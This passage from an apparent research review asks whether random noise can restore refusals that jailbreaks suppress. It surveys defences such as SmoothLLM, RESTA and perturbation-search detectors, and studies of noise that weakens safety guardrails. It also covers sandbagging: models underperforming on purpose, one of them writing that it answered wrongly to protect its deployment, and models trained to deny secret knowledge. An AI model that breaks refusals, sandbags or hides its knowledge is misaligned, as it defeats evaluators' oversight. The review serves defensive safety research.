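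Ordinary activation noise affected Qwen2 far less than Llama. Qwen2's share of harmful answers rose from 29.7% without noise to 30.4% at the 10% level and 33.9% at 15%, while general accuracy dropped by 11 points. Many of the requests Qwen2 answered without noise might have been just below the refusal threshold, but noise produced no net gain in refusals here either.

Extra safety training lowers Llama's rate of harmful answers, but noise still raises that rate by almost as much as before. After 100 further training steps, the model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of requests without noise and 21.1% at the 10% noise level, a rise of 14 points compared with 15 before the training.

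Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz (2025) also found that refusals are fragile. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, they added Gaussian noise to models' activations, which raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27% but left step-by-step reasoning largely intact. If noise weakens refusal before it weakens reasoning, a defender can't judge how much noise is safe by checking that the model still reasons well.

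Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested much larger disturbances in *The Rogue Scalpel*. They drew a random vector, scaled it to between 0.75 and 2 times the average length of an activation, and added it at one layer to every ordinary token of the prompt and the reply. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. A later abstract of the paper gives the range as 1% to 13%.

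In the main test, with 100 harmful requests and 1,000 random vectors, the original version reports average compliance of 17% for Llama 3 8B and 10% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so the share of lost refusals may have been higher. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and much weaker in the late ones, and it did not grow steadily with the vector's length, because very long vectors made replies incoherent.

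The vectors were fixed, so their effects did not average out across tokens as those of fresh noise would. A vector that broke one refusal tended not to break others. If the vectors worked only by pushing along a single refusal direction, those that pointed away from it should have broken many refusals. Whether a refusal breaks seems to depend on how the particular vector interacts with the particular request, which the threshold model leaves out.

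Neither Shahani and colleagues' result nor Korznikov and colleagues' concerns jailbroken prompts, so the two results show that noise can weaken ordinary refusals but not whether it can restore jailbroken ones. The loss of ordinary refusals may be small at Liu and colleagues' 10% level, where adding noise once moves the activation along any one direction by only about 0.16% of the activation's length. If the gap between harmful and harmless requests is a tenth of that length, the shift is 0.02 threshold units. Even if it built up over 32 layers without decay, it would reach only 0.12 units, and the model in the example would lose fewer than one in a thousand of its refusals.

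The actual loss was far larger. Many requests may already have been close to the threshold, or the noise may have damaged something other than the harm signal. The gap may also be much smaller than a tenth. At a fiftieth, the built-up push would be about 0.62 units, close to the best level in the example, so the lost refusals would be expected. A researcher can distinguish these cases by measuring the gap and the activation length in the same model before adding noise.

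### When noise becomes information

Added noise can move some requests over a threshold, and models can also detect it. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this on four models in the first version of their paper and on eight, with between 8 and 36 billion parameters, in the revised version. They showed a model two sentences, added noise to its activations for one, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. All eight models reached about 80% accuracy or more at some noise level, and most reached 100%.

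In a harder test, the models were given one sentence and asked whether anything had perturbed it. Without noise, no model answered "Yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise level that left simple comprehension intact, most of them answered "Yes" at least 95.9% of the time. They rarely answered "Yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "No", so the noise did not just make them answer "Yes" to any question.

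None of this concerned refusal, but it suggests another way noise could affect refusals. A model might decline a noisy request because it looks garbled or suspicious. Refusals would then rise for harmless requests too. If the model had learned to be more wary of odd-looking text on sensitive subjects, refusals might rise more for harmful requests than for harmless ones. That would look like stochastic resonance even though no weak signal had crossed a threshold.

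A disturbance can also shift a model's answers without the model detecting anything. When Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether they had injected a "thought" into its activations, it appeared to answer with up to 97% accuracy. But the same injections made "Yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Injections at the first layer shifted answers by an average of 1.7 logits towards "Yes", while those in the second half of the network shifted them by an average of about 0.4 logits towards "No".

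Those injections were concept vectors, and random noise may not produce such a consistent shift. But a similar shift favouring the opening of a refusal over that of an answer would make the model refuse more often without making it any better at recognising harm. For example, if the refusal's opening trailed by 2 logits, a shift of 1.7 logits in its favour would raise its chance of being selected at temperature 1 from 12% to about 43%.

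Fornasiere and colleagues' measurements also indicate how precisely an experimenter would have to choose the noise level. Besides the upper limit for simple comprehension, they found a lower limit, the highest level that had no visible effect on each model's choice between the two sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lower limit was 0.003 and the upper limit was 0.010. Across the eight models, the upper limit was only about two to four times the lower one, but the upper limit itself ranged from 0.004 in Mistral Small 24B to 0.27 in Seed-OSS 36B. Noise too weak for a model to locate could still affect refusal, but a search that raised the noise tenfold at each step could skip all the levels between no effect and a damaged model.

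## Experiments that add noise to jailbroken prompts

Most researchers who have added noise to jailbroken prompts were trying to build a defence, not looking for stochastic resonance. They usually counted harmful answers rather than refusals, and combined the noise with a vote, a rewrite or a search. Their results are still the most direct evidence on whether noise can restore refusal.

### Random edits to the text

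SmoothLLM, the earliest of these defences, takes a majority vote over randomly edited copies of a prompt. Without it, GCG suffixes got harmful answers from Vicuna 98% of the time and from Llama 2 51% of the time. Robey and colleagues could bring both rates below 1% by editing 10% of the suffix, though only with some types of edit. The full defence edits the whole prompt because a defender can't know where a suffix begins. It also brought both rates below 1% when it used random swaps and more than six copies.

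The vote hides how often a single altered copy fails to produce a harmful answer, but a test with two copies gives a lower bound. With two copies, SmoothLLM returns a harmful answer only if both copies produce one. When 10% of characters were swapped, this happened for 13.9% of the GCG prompts on Vicuna. If one altered copy of a prompt produces a harmful answer with probability $p$, two independent copies both do so with probability $p^2$. The average of $p^2$ across prompts is then 0.139, so the average of $p$ is at most $\sqrt{0.139}$, or 37%. At least 63% of single copies therefore failed, which is more than symmetric noise around a subthreshold signal could achieve. When the edits overwrote one contiguous patch instead, the rate with two copies was 39.8%, and the same calculation shows only that at least 37% of single copies failed.

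When a noisy copy of a jailbroken prompt fails, the model has not necessarily refused. With four or fewer copies, Robey and colleagues found that editing 20% of the characters sometimes led to a higher attack success rate than editing fewer. They noted that the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and that some automated judges count this reply as a jailbreak. Such misjudgments probably caused the rise, although a success rate that falls and then rises as noise increases looks like an upside-down stochastic resonance peak.

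Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how the success of single copies changes with the number of edits, without a vote. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 7B, with $k$ randomly swapped characters, this curve fitted their results:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

The curve starts at 31% with no edits, drops to 15% after two and 4% after six, and levels off just above 1%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each edit has the same chance of hitting one, the chance of missing them all shrinks by a constant factor with every edit, which gives an exponential curve. But the fitted factor implies that each edit has a 31% chance of hitting a critical character, so almost a third of the characters would have to be critical. A few critical tokens would fit better, because changing any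 character of a token usually changes the whole token.

Readable jailbreaks are harder to disrupt this way. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's tests, PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher value. In Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

### Random numbers in the embeddings

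RESTA, the smoothed-embeddings defence, is closer to the theory's noise because it adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings instead of changing characters. Hase and colleagues tested it on Vicuna 13B with noise along each embedding's own direction. At a noise level of 1.0, GCG's success rate fell from 94% to 2% and PAIR's from 84% to 30%. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well it follows ordinary instructions, fell from 61.5% to 50.3%. SmoothLLM reduced that score to 27.8% and left PAIR's success rate at 66%.

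Hase and colleagues also tried adding independent noise to every entry of the embedding. GCG's success rate fell from nearly its undefended level to zero as sigma rose from 0.01 to 0.04. Noise along the embedding's own direction needed a sigma of 0.2 to 1.2 for a similar effect.

Directional noise needs a much larger sigma than independent noise, mostly because sigma measures different things in the two methods. An embedding in Vicuna 13B has 5,120 entries, so an independent noise vector is about 72 times as long as its sigma, or 0.7 to 2.9 units over this range. Directional noise uses a single random number per token, so its typical length equals its sigma. It therefore achieved the same effect with a shorter vector. Hase and colleagues meant directional noise to leave the embedding's direction unchanged, but a large negative random number reverses it.

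RESTA's token-by-token vote differs from SmoothLLM's in a way that may favour refusal, because a token can win even if fewer than half of the copies chose it. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, while answers may open in several ways. If four of ten copies began with an apology and the other six split evenly between two different openings, the apology would win. A drop in harmful answers under RESTA therefore doesn't show that the typical noisy copy refused. (Many jailbreaks also dictate how the answer should begin, which would reduce this advantage.)

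RESTA adds noise only for the first 20 tokens of the reply, then goes back to the clean prompt, with the jailbreak intact. Yet it cut Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers from 69% to zero against a random-search attack, which changes tokens of a suffix at random and keeps the changes that help. Noise at the start was apparently enough to prevent harmful answers, at least within the 150 tokens that Hase and colleagues allowed for each reply. A judge model labeled replies only as safe or unsafe, so the results don't show how many of the safe replies were refusals.

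Continuous noise does not stop every jailbreak. Attackers can also jailbreak models that accept images by making small changes to an image's pixels. In *FORCE* (2025), such an attack on Idefics3 8B succeeded 64% of the time without a defence. With random pixel noise of up to 32 units on a scale of 0 to 255, it still succeeded 62 to 68% of the time. The highest rate came at a middle noise level, though differences this small could be chance.

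### Noise followed by repair

Random edits produce damaged text of a kind that was rare in the model's training data. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to repair it. The defence edits random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then rewrites the copy as normal text, for example by correcting, paraphrasing or summarising it. The model answers each rewritten copy, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse.

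In the best version, a small neural network chooses the type of rewrite. It was trained both to defend against jailbreaks and to preserve useful answers to ordinary prompts. On Vicuna 7B, this version cut GCG's success rate from 95% to 0% and PAIR's from 98% to 20%. The success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that learns and combines strategies for writing readable jailbreaks, fell from 80% to 38%. Accuracy on ordinary instructions fell from 38.1% to 36.7%, whereas SmoothLLM reduced it to 19.8%.

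How much of this comes from the noise depends on the model. On Vicuna, the edits alone cut GCG's success rate from 95.2% to 7.2%, so they accounted for most of the reduction. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the edits alone cut it from 19.4% to 10.3%, and adding the rewriting step lowered it to 1.0%. Much of the noise is gone before the model reads a repaired prompt, so a refusal of that prompt can't depend on noise still being present.

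Lin and colleagues also compared types of edit, changing 10% of the text in each of ten copies:

| Attack | Success with no defence | Success after character edits | Success after word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 95% | 3–10% | 17–26% |
| PAIR | 98% | 72–78% | 50–60% |

Character edits worked better against gibberish suffixes, and word edits worked better against readable text. The exact figures depend on the set-up. In the same paper's main comparison, PAIR has a 52% success rate under SmoothLLM, which also edits characters. But the effect of a given amount of noise still depends on the kind of text the jailbreak uses, as well as on how much harm signal it leaves.

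The defence moved prompts noticeably less in a plot of their embeddings when it succeeded than when it failed, so the failures weren't simply cases in which the disturbance was too small.

The paper includes a guarantee that applies to any defence based on a majority vote. If a single altered copy leads to refusal with probability $\alpha$, a vote over $N$ independent copies refuses with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ provided that

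$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2N}}$$

With ten copies and a target of 95%, the bound requires $\alpha$, the probability that a single copy leads to refusal, to be at least 89%. The bound is cautious, and calculating the probability directly lowers the requirement to about 70%. But $\alpha$ has to exceed one half however many copies the defender uses.

### Searching for the right disturbance

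In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, the same group (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) then dropped the vote and looked for a single disturbance that makes the model refuse. They reason that successful jailbreaks should be rare and surrounded by similar prompts that fail, because an attacker usually starts with a request that the model refuses and revises it until the model answers. A small disturbance could therefore turn a jailbreak back into a refused prompt. Ordinary prompts aren't surrounded by refused prompts, so the same disturbance shouldn't make the model refuse them.

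To test this, the researchers collected successful jailbreaks from five attacks: GCG, PAIR, random search, AutoDAN-Turbo and I-FSJ, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The target models were Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the basic version, they added noise to one randomly chosen entry of a token's embedding. They tried strengths from −30 to +30 in steps of 0.05, about 1,200 settings per prompt, and recorded whether the model refused, carried on much as before, or produced gibberish.

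Lin and colleagues report that they could always find a strength at which the model refused a jailbroken prompt, but that an exhaustive search found no such strength for benign prompts. The model produced gibberish mostly at strengths above 20 for both kinds of prompt.

For jailbroken prompts, noise strengths that caused refusal alternated with strengths that had no effect, rather than forming a single band. The researchers had expected a symmetrical pattern in which weak noise, up to a strength of about 10, would change nothing, moderate noise from 10 to 20 would cause refusals, and stronger noise would cause gibberish.

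This is hard to reconcile with a simple threshold. If the harm signal changed in proportion to the number added to the entry, the model would refuse beyond some point in one direction and never in the other. The alternation suggests that the layers in between turn a steady increase in the added number into irregular changes in the harm signal.

Stochastic resonance could still appear in the average over randomly drawn strengths. The probability of drawing a strength at which the model refuses could rise and then fall as the noise level increased. Lin and colleagues mapped the outcomes of individual strengths, so their sweep doesn't directly show such a curve.

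### Where the disturbance works

Disturbing the last token of the prompt worked best. Disturbing words from a jailbreak's fictional framing worked slightly better than disturbing its most harmful words, which did about as well as disturbing random tokens. No embedding entry mattered more than the others, and disturbing 5, 10 or 20 entries brought no more refusals than disturbing one.

Lin and colleagues found that noise was less likely to restore refusal when they added it deeper in the network, and that only very strong noise had any effect in the intermediate layers. They suggest that early noise works better because it has more layers in which to grow. In other experiments, disturbances faded as they passed through the layers, so this explanation may be wrong. Early noise may instead work by changing which token the model appears to be reading, before the model has interpreted the prompt.

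Kwon's controls also suggest that random disturbances inside the network restore few refusals, at least against an attack that supplies the opening of the reply. In a second experiment, Kwon added the average difference between the model's activations when it refuses and when it complies under the attack. This brought the refusal rate back to 74% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 69% in Phi-3-mini, compared with 0% and 2% for random vectors of the same length. The two experiments disturbed different tokens, which may be why random vectors had some effect in the earlier experiment and almost none in this one.

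Sampling noise didn't help against this attack either. At a temperature of 0.7, the model still refused none of the attacked prompts. When Kwon also added the harm direction, refusals rose to 50% with no sampling noise but only 21% at a temperature of 0.7. Sampling noise therefore reduced refusals when the harm signal was already strong enough to cause them.

### A few destinations

Lin and colleagues gathered about 1,000 successful disturbances from 30 prompts and found the token in the model's vocabulary whose embedding was closest to each disturbed embedding. After a small disturbance, the closest token was often still the original. Otherwise, it was usually one of a few "anchor" tokens. Three word fragments accounted for 90% of cases in Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share a vocabulary. In Qwen 2.5, the word "aquarium" alone accounted for 59%.

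These tokens have no obvious connection with refusal. They may just be the closest tokens to many embeddings that have moved far in any direction, which would also fit the finding that the choice of entry made no difference. Looking up the closest tokens for disturbances that failed to restore refusal would help to settle this, because the same tokens would appear there too if geometry were the whole explanation.

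The anchors speed up the search in any case. For each prompt, the detector moves a token's embedding towards each anchor in four steps and checks for a refusal at every step. If none appears, it tries random strengths, narrowing the range whenever the model produces gibberish. It labels the prompt a jailbreak as soon as the model refuses, and otherwise lets the model answer the original prompt. The noise therefore doesn't degrade ordinary answers, which avoids much of the harm described in the previous section. Vicuna's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, stayed at 47.0%.

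The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector caught, and the share of ordinary prompts that it wrongly flagged.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Random search | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo | False alarms, AlpacaEval | False alarms, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 1% | 2% |
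| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 87% | 98% | 99% | 52% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the perfect scores for Llama 2 are weak evidence. In the paper's main comparison, GCG succeeded against the undefended model only 3% of the time and PAIR never did, so there were few jailbreaks to catch, if any. The other results are impressive, especially with so few false alarms. AutoDAN-Turbo was the exception in every model. It is also the strongest attack on the list, and it produces readable text.

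On Vicuna 13B, Lin and colleagues compared their search with the two earlier defences. The figures are attack success rates.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Random search | I-FSJ | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 69% | 89% | 95% | 75% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 55% | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| RESTA | 2% | 30% | 44% | 35% | 44% |
| Search for a disturbance | 1% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 26% |

Attackers who knew about the search and optimised against it did only a little better. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate rose from 26% to 33% on Vicuna, from 10% to 17% on Llama 2, and from 29% to 30% on Qwen.

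### Why a successful search is weaker evidence than a successful draw

Lin and colleagues' detector keeps trying disturbances until one makes the model refuse, whereas a defender who adds random noise has to accept whatever the draw produces. Because a single refusal is enough, the detector can catch most jailbreaks even with a disturbance that rarely restores refusal, as in the any-of-20 calculation earlier.

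Random search needed an average of about 3 tries on Llama 2, 10 on Vicuna and 18 on Qwen to reach its final detection rate. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be roughly 38%, 10% and 6%, so a single try on Vicuna or Qwen would probably leave most jailbreaks working.

The comparison with SmoothLLM and RESTA is also uneven because their votes can discard a refusal that appears in only one or two of ten copies, whereas the search acts on it. Some of the search's advantage probably comes from acting on these rare refusals and not from a better kind of noise. A fairer test would apply the same rule to all the defences and compare them at equal false-alarm rates.

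The finding that a suitable disturbance always exists is compatible with a detection rate of 52%, because the finding comes from trying about 1,200 strengths and the detection rate from a limited search. The detection rate reached about 90% with 50 tries and kept rising as the researchers extended the limit to 300. But more tries also give harmless prompts more chances to trigger a refusal. The detector wrongly flagged 1 to 2% of ordinary prompts in some tests, so the claim that no disturbance makes the model refuse a benign prompt must have exceptions, unless the model already refused those prompts without noise.

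The false-alarm figures come entirely from the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval and IFEval. A 2% false-alarm rate over 50 independent tries would mean that each try had a 0.04% chance of causing a refusal, so these prompts must be far from refusal. Harmless requests that sound dangerous may be much closer. Without any noise or jailbreak, Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 59% of such requests in Kwon's tests, compared with 8% of ordinary ones. If the model normally answers one of these requests but refuses it on 2% of independent noisy tries, the chance of at least one refusal in 50 such tries is 64%.

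Lin and colleagues' benign prompts also had no jailbreak framing, so the low false-alarm rate doesn't show whether the defence detects harm or just jailbreaks. This may not matter much in practice, since few ordinary users write prompts that resemble an optimised jailbreak, but it matters a great deal for the stochastic resonance explanation.

*Gradient Cuff* (2024) describes an earlier detector that limits false alarms. It first rejects a prompt if most of the model's sampled replies are refusals. Otherwise, it estimates how sharply the tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly, and rejects the prompt if the change is steep. The operator tests harmless prompts and sets the cut-off for steepness so that the total share of them rejected stays below a chosen limit, such as 5%. The small changes to the prompt help measure how close it is to being refused, but none of them has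 to cause a refusal. The false-alarm rate still depends on which harmless prompts the operator chooses.

Lin and colleagues also extended their method to models whose embeddings a defender can't access. They found disturbances on an open model, matched each disturbed embedding to nearby tokens, and substituted the corresponding words into the prompt. The altered prompts made GPT-4.1 refuse 56% of AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks and Gemini 2.5 refuse 76%. These rates required many substitutions per prompt. With one substitution, the detection rates were 18% and 22%.

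Substituting words detected more AutoDAN-Turbo jailbreaks than adding the embedding noise that the substitutions came from, even on the same model. The detection rate rose from 65% to 75% on Vicuna, from 68% to 85% on Llama 2 and from 52% to 71% on Qwen. Having many candidates to try probably helped, but swapping a word was enough, without finely adjusted noise. The paper's false-alarm figures are for the embedding version, and trying many substitutions could well cause more false alarms.

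### When random edits lead to more harmful answers

All the attacks in these tests came from automated methods that search for a working prompt. People also write jailbreaks by hand, and a small change won't necessarily break those. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 handwritten jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, mostly role-plays, invented scenarios and similar framings. They tested SmoothLLM on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using ten copies of each prompt and random swaps of 10% of the characters.

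| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |

Across the six models, SmoothLLM raised the number of harmful answers from 80 to 91 out of 600. Four of the models refused every request without a defence, so noise could only leave their results unchanged or make them worse. Only Phi-4 and Granite could improve, and one did while the other got worse.

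Granite's improvement could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.32). Phi-4's increase is less likely to be (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest increase among many comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues didn't correct for their number. They also treated the results with and without SmoothLLM as separate samples, although both came from the same 100 prompts. A better test would count how many prompts switched from refusal to a harmful answer and how many switched the other way. If 14 of Phi-4's prompts switched to a harmful answer and none switched to refusal, the evidence for an increase would be very strong. If 38 switched to a harmful answer and 24 to refusal, it would be much weaker, and the noise would have restored refusal for every prompt that Phi-4 originally answered.

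Pratap and colleagues suggest that the edits preserve the meaning of a role-play but garble its text, which Phi-4 had been trained to refuse in its clean form. If a model is already close to the threshold between refusing and answering, this could tip it into answering. But SmoothLLM takes a majority vote across edited copies of the prompt, so the edits would have to make refusal less likely in the typical copy. They would therefore be shifting the model towards answering as well as adding noise.

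The explanation is a hypothesis, because Pratap and colleagues did not measure Phi-4's internal harm or refusal signals or vary the number of edits in this test. They predict that more edits should widen the gap between the defended and undefended rates in borderline models. They also did not test how often the models refused harmless requests, so Granite's slight improvement might have come with more unnecessary refusals.

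Pratap and colleagues saw a larger effect with Self-Denoised Smoothing, another defence that uses randomness. It hides 30% of the tokens at random, has the same model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven copies. The attack success rate on Granite fell from 56% to 28%, a drop too large to attribute to chance, while the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36% (p ≈ 0.06). Pratap and colleagues think hiding tokens sometimes removed enough of the role-play to help Granite, but that the model often rebuilt the jailbreak when it filled the gaps, because the remaining text made the missing words easy to guess. Semantic smoothing, which rewrites the prompts without random damage, helped neither model. Granite's rate rose to 62.5% and Phi-4's to 32%.

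## Noise that recovers weak or suppressed behaviour in other networks

The experiments on jailbroken prompts did not measure how much harm signal was left for the noise to amplify. Other networks allow cleaner tests because the experimenter can know what is hidden. A researcher can dim a picture by a chosen amount, calculate the correct answer to a question from a simulation, or study a model that shows an ability only when given a password.

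### Faint digits

Ludwig (2019) trained a small recurrent network, with one layer of 20 units, to recognise handwritten digits and to label black images as empty. It classified about 95% of normal images correctly. When Ludwig reduced the contrast to a fifth, the network usually labelled the digits as empty. Adding random numbers to the pixels usually made it detect a digit again and partly restored its ability to identify which one. As the noise increased, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. Fainter digits needed more noise.

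This is a direct case of stochastic resonance in an artificial network. The "empty" label, which the network chooses when the evidence for a digit is too weak, is a reasonable stand-in for a model's failure to refuse. When Ludwig removed the label and forced the network to choose a digit, noise no longer helped, and accuracy was higher than it had been with the label and the noise. The network could evidently still tell many of the faint digits apart, but that information was lost when it labelled them empty. Changing the decision rule worked better than adding noise, as the theory predicts.

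Some of the improvement may have come from brightness instead of randomness. Ludwig replaced negative noise values with zero, so the noise made every image brighter on average, but did not compare this with a constant increase in brightness. Ludwig also reports overall accuracy but not how often noise made the network classify a black image as a digit, an error equivalent to refusing a harmless request.

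Showing the network the same faint digit several times, with fresh noise each time, didn't help. Ludwig suspects this is because the network was trained on identical repeated images, so it never learned to combine differing views. The best noise level is also hard to choose in practice, because it depends on how faint the digit is. A defender faces the same problem if different jailbreaks leave different amounts of harm signal.

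### Other ways a network can benefit from noise

A network can perform best at a moderate noise level without stochastic resonance. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, added noise to recurrent networks during training and then varied it during testing. On tasks such as computing a sine curve or steering a particle through a maze, many networks did best at or near the noise level they had trained with, and did worse when the noise was removed.

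The cause was a unit that clips negative values to zero. If its input is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the unit discards the negative half of the noise and its average output is about 0.4. Training adjusts the rest of the network to compensate for that extra 0.4. This compensation remains when the experimenter removes the noise, so the network's answers are less accurate. Networks that received the noise after the clipping step did best with no noise.

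Eckstein and Srinivasan describe this as overfitting to the noise and distinguish it from stochastic resonance, which occurs only in a system with badly chosen settings. Here training had chosen the settings well, but for a noisy environment. A peak in a graph of performance against noise is therefore weak evidence of stochastic resonance unless the experimenter knows how the network was trained. The clipping also turned zero-mean noise into a steady shift inside the network. An experimenter can check for such a shift by replacing the noise with its average effect.

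Noise can also help a model that was not specially trained with noise. Won studied Chronos-2, a general-purpose model that predicts how a series of measurements will continue, in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026). Won gave the model a record of a simulated machine's inputs and outputs, then had it predict how the output would change under a different future input. The simulation supplied the true answer.

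Chronos-2 responded too weakly, typically predicting changes that were 33 to 80% of their true size. For a simple oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, its error was 0.67, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Adding Gaussian noise to the recorded outputs reduced this error to 0.36, and also reduced the error for the other five kinds of machine. Won averaged four noisy forecasts, but a single noisy forecast gave 90% of the improvement, so averaging explains little of it.

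The model's unfamiliarity with such data may explain this result better than a weak signal gaining strength. The result resembles that effect, but Won identified no threshold. Deleting 25% of the recorded outputs at random also helped, though less than noise did, and deleting 75% made the forecasts worse. As with steering, a benefit can peak at a moderate dose without added noise. After 26 minutes of further training on simulated machines, the oscillator error was 0.17, and noise no longer helped with any of the six kinds of machine. Won suggests that the noise had been compensating for a gap in the original training, but doesn't claim to know the internal mechanism.

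The record itself contained nearly all the information required. A standard engineering method fitted to the same oscillator data had an error of 0.01.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test, is closer to a jailbreak, because something actively suppresses behaviour that the model is capable of. Tice and colleagues studied three forms of it. Some models were prompted to answer incorrectly. Others were "password-locked", meaning they were trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. In the third form, Mistral Large was told to do its best, but it also read a developer's note saying that a model that did too well on arithmetic would not be deployed.

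The researchers raised the weight noise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, drawing new noise at each step, and repeated the sweep five times. They then calculated an improvement ratio:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{best accuracy of any noisy model}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

A ratio of 2 means the best noisy model got twice as many answers right. The table gives the extremes and some other informative cases. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, AI2 contains school science questions, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge.

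| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio, normal | Ratio, underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, WMDP | Prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Prompt | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Phi-3 Medium, AI2 | Prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral 7B, WMDP | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Developer's note | 1.075 | 1.515 |

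Across all tests, normal models had ratios of 1.00 to 1.14, and underperforming ones had ratios of 1.18 to 10.29. For Mistral Large, the normal condition was a note saying it would not be deployed if it did *badly*. With the original note, it solved about two thirds of 30 problems without noise, and two noisy versions solved all 30. Those two versions didn't mention the note in their reasoning, whereas the model without noise had written that it was giving a wrong answer to protect its chances of deployment.

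### The best of 500

Five sweeps of 100 noise levels produce 500 noisy models, and the best of them will usually score higher than the original by chance alone. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60%, noise has no effect on it, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 percentage points. The best of 500 independent scores would typically be about 66%, or 1.10 times the true accuracy.

Tice and colleagues chose the best noisy versions of the normal models in the same way, so those models provide a control for this. Their ratios never exceeded 1.14, so luck can't easily explain ratios of 3 or 5. But the control is imperfect because the underperforming models started from lower scores. For a model that scores 20%, the same 2-point variation would produce a ratio of about 1.30. A normal model that scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, however much the noise helps. A genuinely weak model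 with the same starting score would be a fairer control.

Random guessing could also account for part of the largest ratio. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means Phi-3 Medium started below 10%. Guessing on four-option questions scores 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the right answers. Noise that made it guess would have multiplied its score by at least 2.5. The GSM8K results are more convincing, because the model has to produce a number and a guess is almost never right.

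The ratio also overstates what noise can do for a defender, because it describes the best draw rather than the typical one. Tice and colleagues partly address this by looking at single sweeps, 61% to 100% of which, depending on the model, beat the best ratio for the corresponding normal model. But the result from a single sweep is still the best of 100 noise levels. That is enough for an evaluator looking for hidden ability, because one strong score shows that the ability exists.

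In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) more recently measured how weight noise affects a normal model. They increased the noise in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters while it answered reasoning questions. Accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%, then collapsed, with no usable range in between. If other models behave similarly, any recovery of hidden ability has to happen before the collapse, and an experimenter who raises the noise in large steps could miss the recovery.

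### A harder test

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, got much weaker results from models designed to be hard to catch. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, first repeated the experiment with models prompted to underperform. Noise typically about doubled these models' scores, as before. They then tested Cedar and Oak, two password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar had been trained to imitate a weaker model's answers.

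The average ratio was 1.094 on tests where Cedar and Oak were underperforming and 1.038 on tests where they were performing well. These models hid less of their ability, so even full recovery would not have produced a ratio of 5 or 10. On the four tests where Cedar underperformed, the password raised its accuracy by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. Even so, noise usually recovered only a small part of what the password did.

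Noise often improved the models' scores even when the prompt included the password. Taylor and colleagues found that models improved more the further their scores had fallen below the original Llama's, with a correlation of 0.74, and that this relationship was similar with and without the password. They conclude that noise reveals underused ability whether or not the model is hiding it deliberately. Part of the correlation is built into the calculation, because a low starting score increases both the measured shortfall and the improvement ratio. But because noise also raised scores with the password in place, an improvement under noise doesn't prove that a model was deliberately suppressing its ability.

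The same caution applies to refusal. If noise makes a model refuse a jailbroken request, the jailbreak may have been suppressing a refusal, or the model may refuse that request some of the time even without noise.

### Secrets that noise mostly fails to reveal

Noise has been less effective at making models reveal information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed an encoded instruction, and the third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. The researchers added Gaussian noise to the residual stream, asked for the secret directly, and had a second model guess it from the reply.

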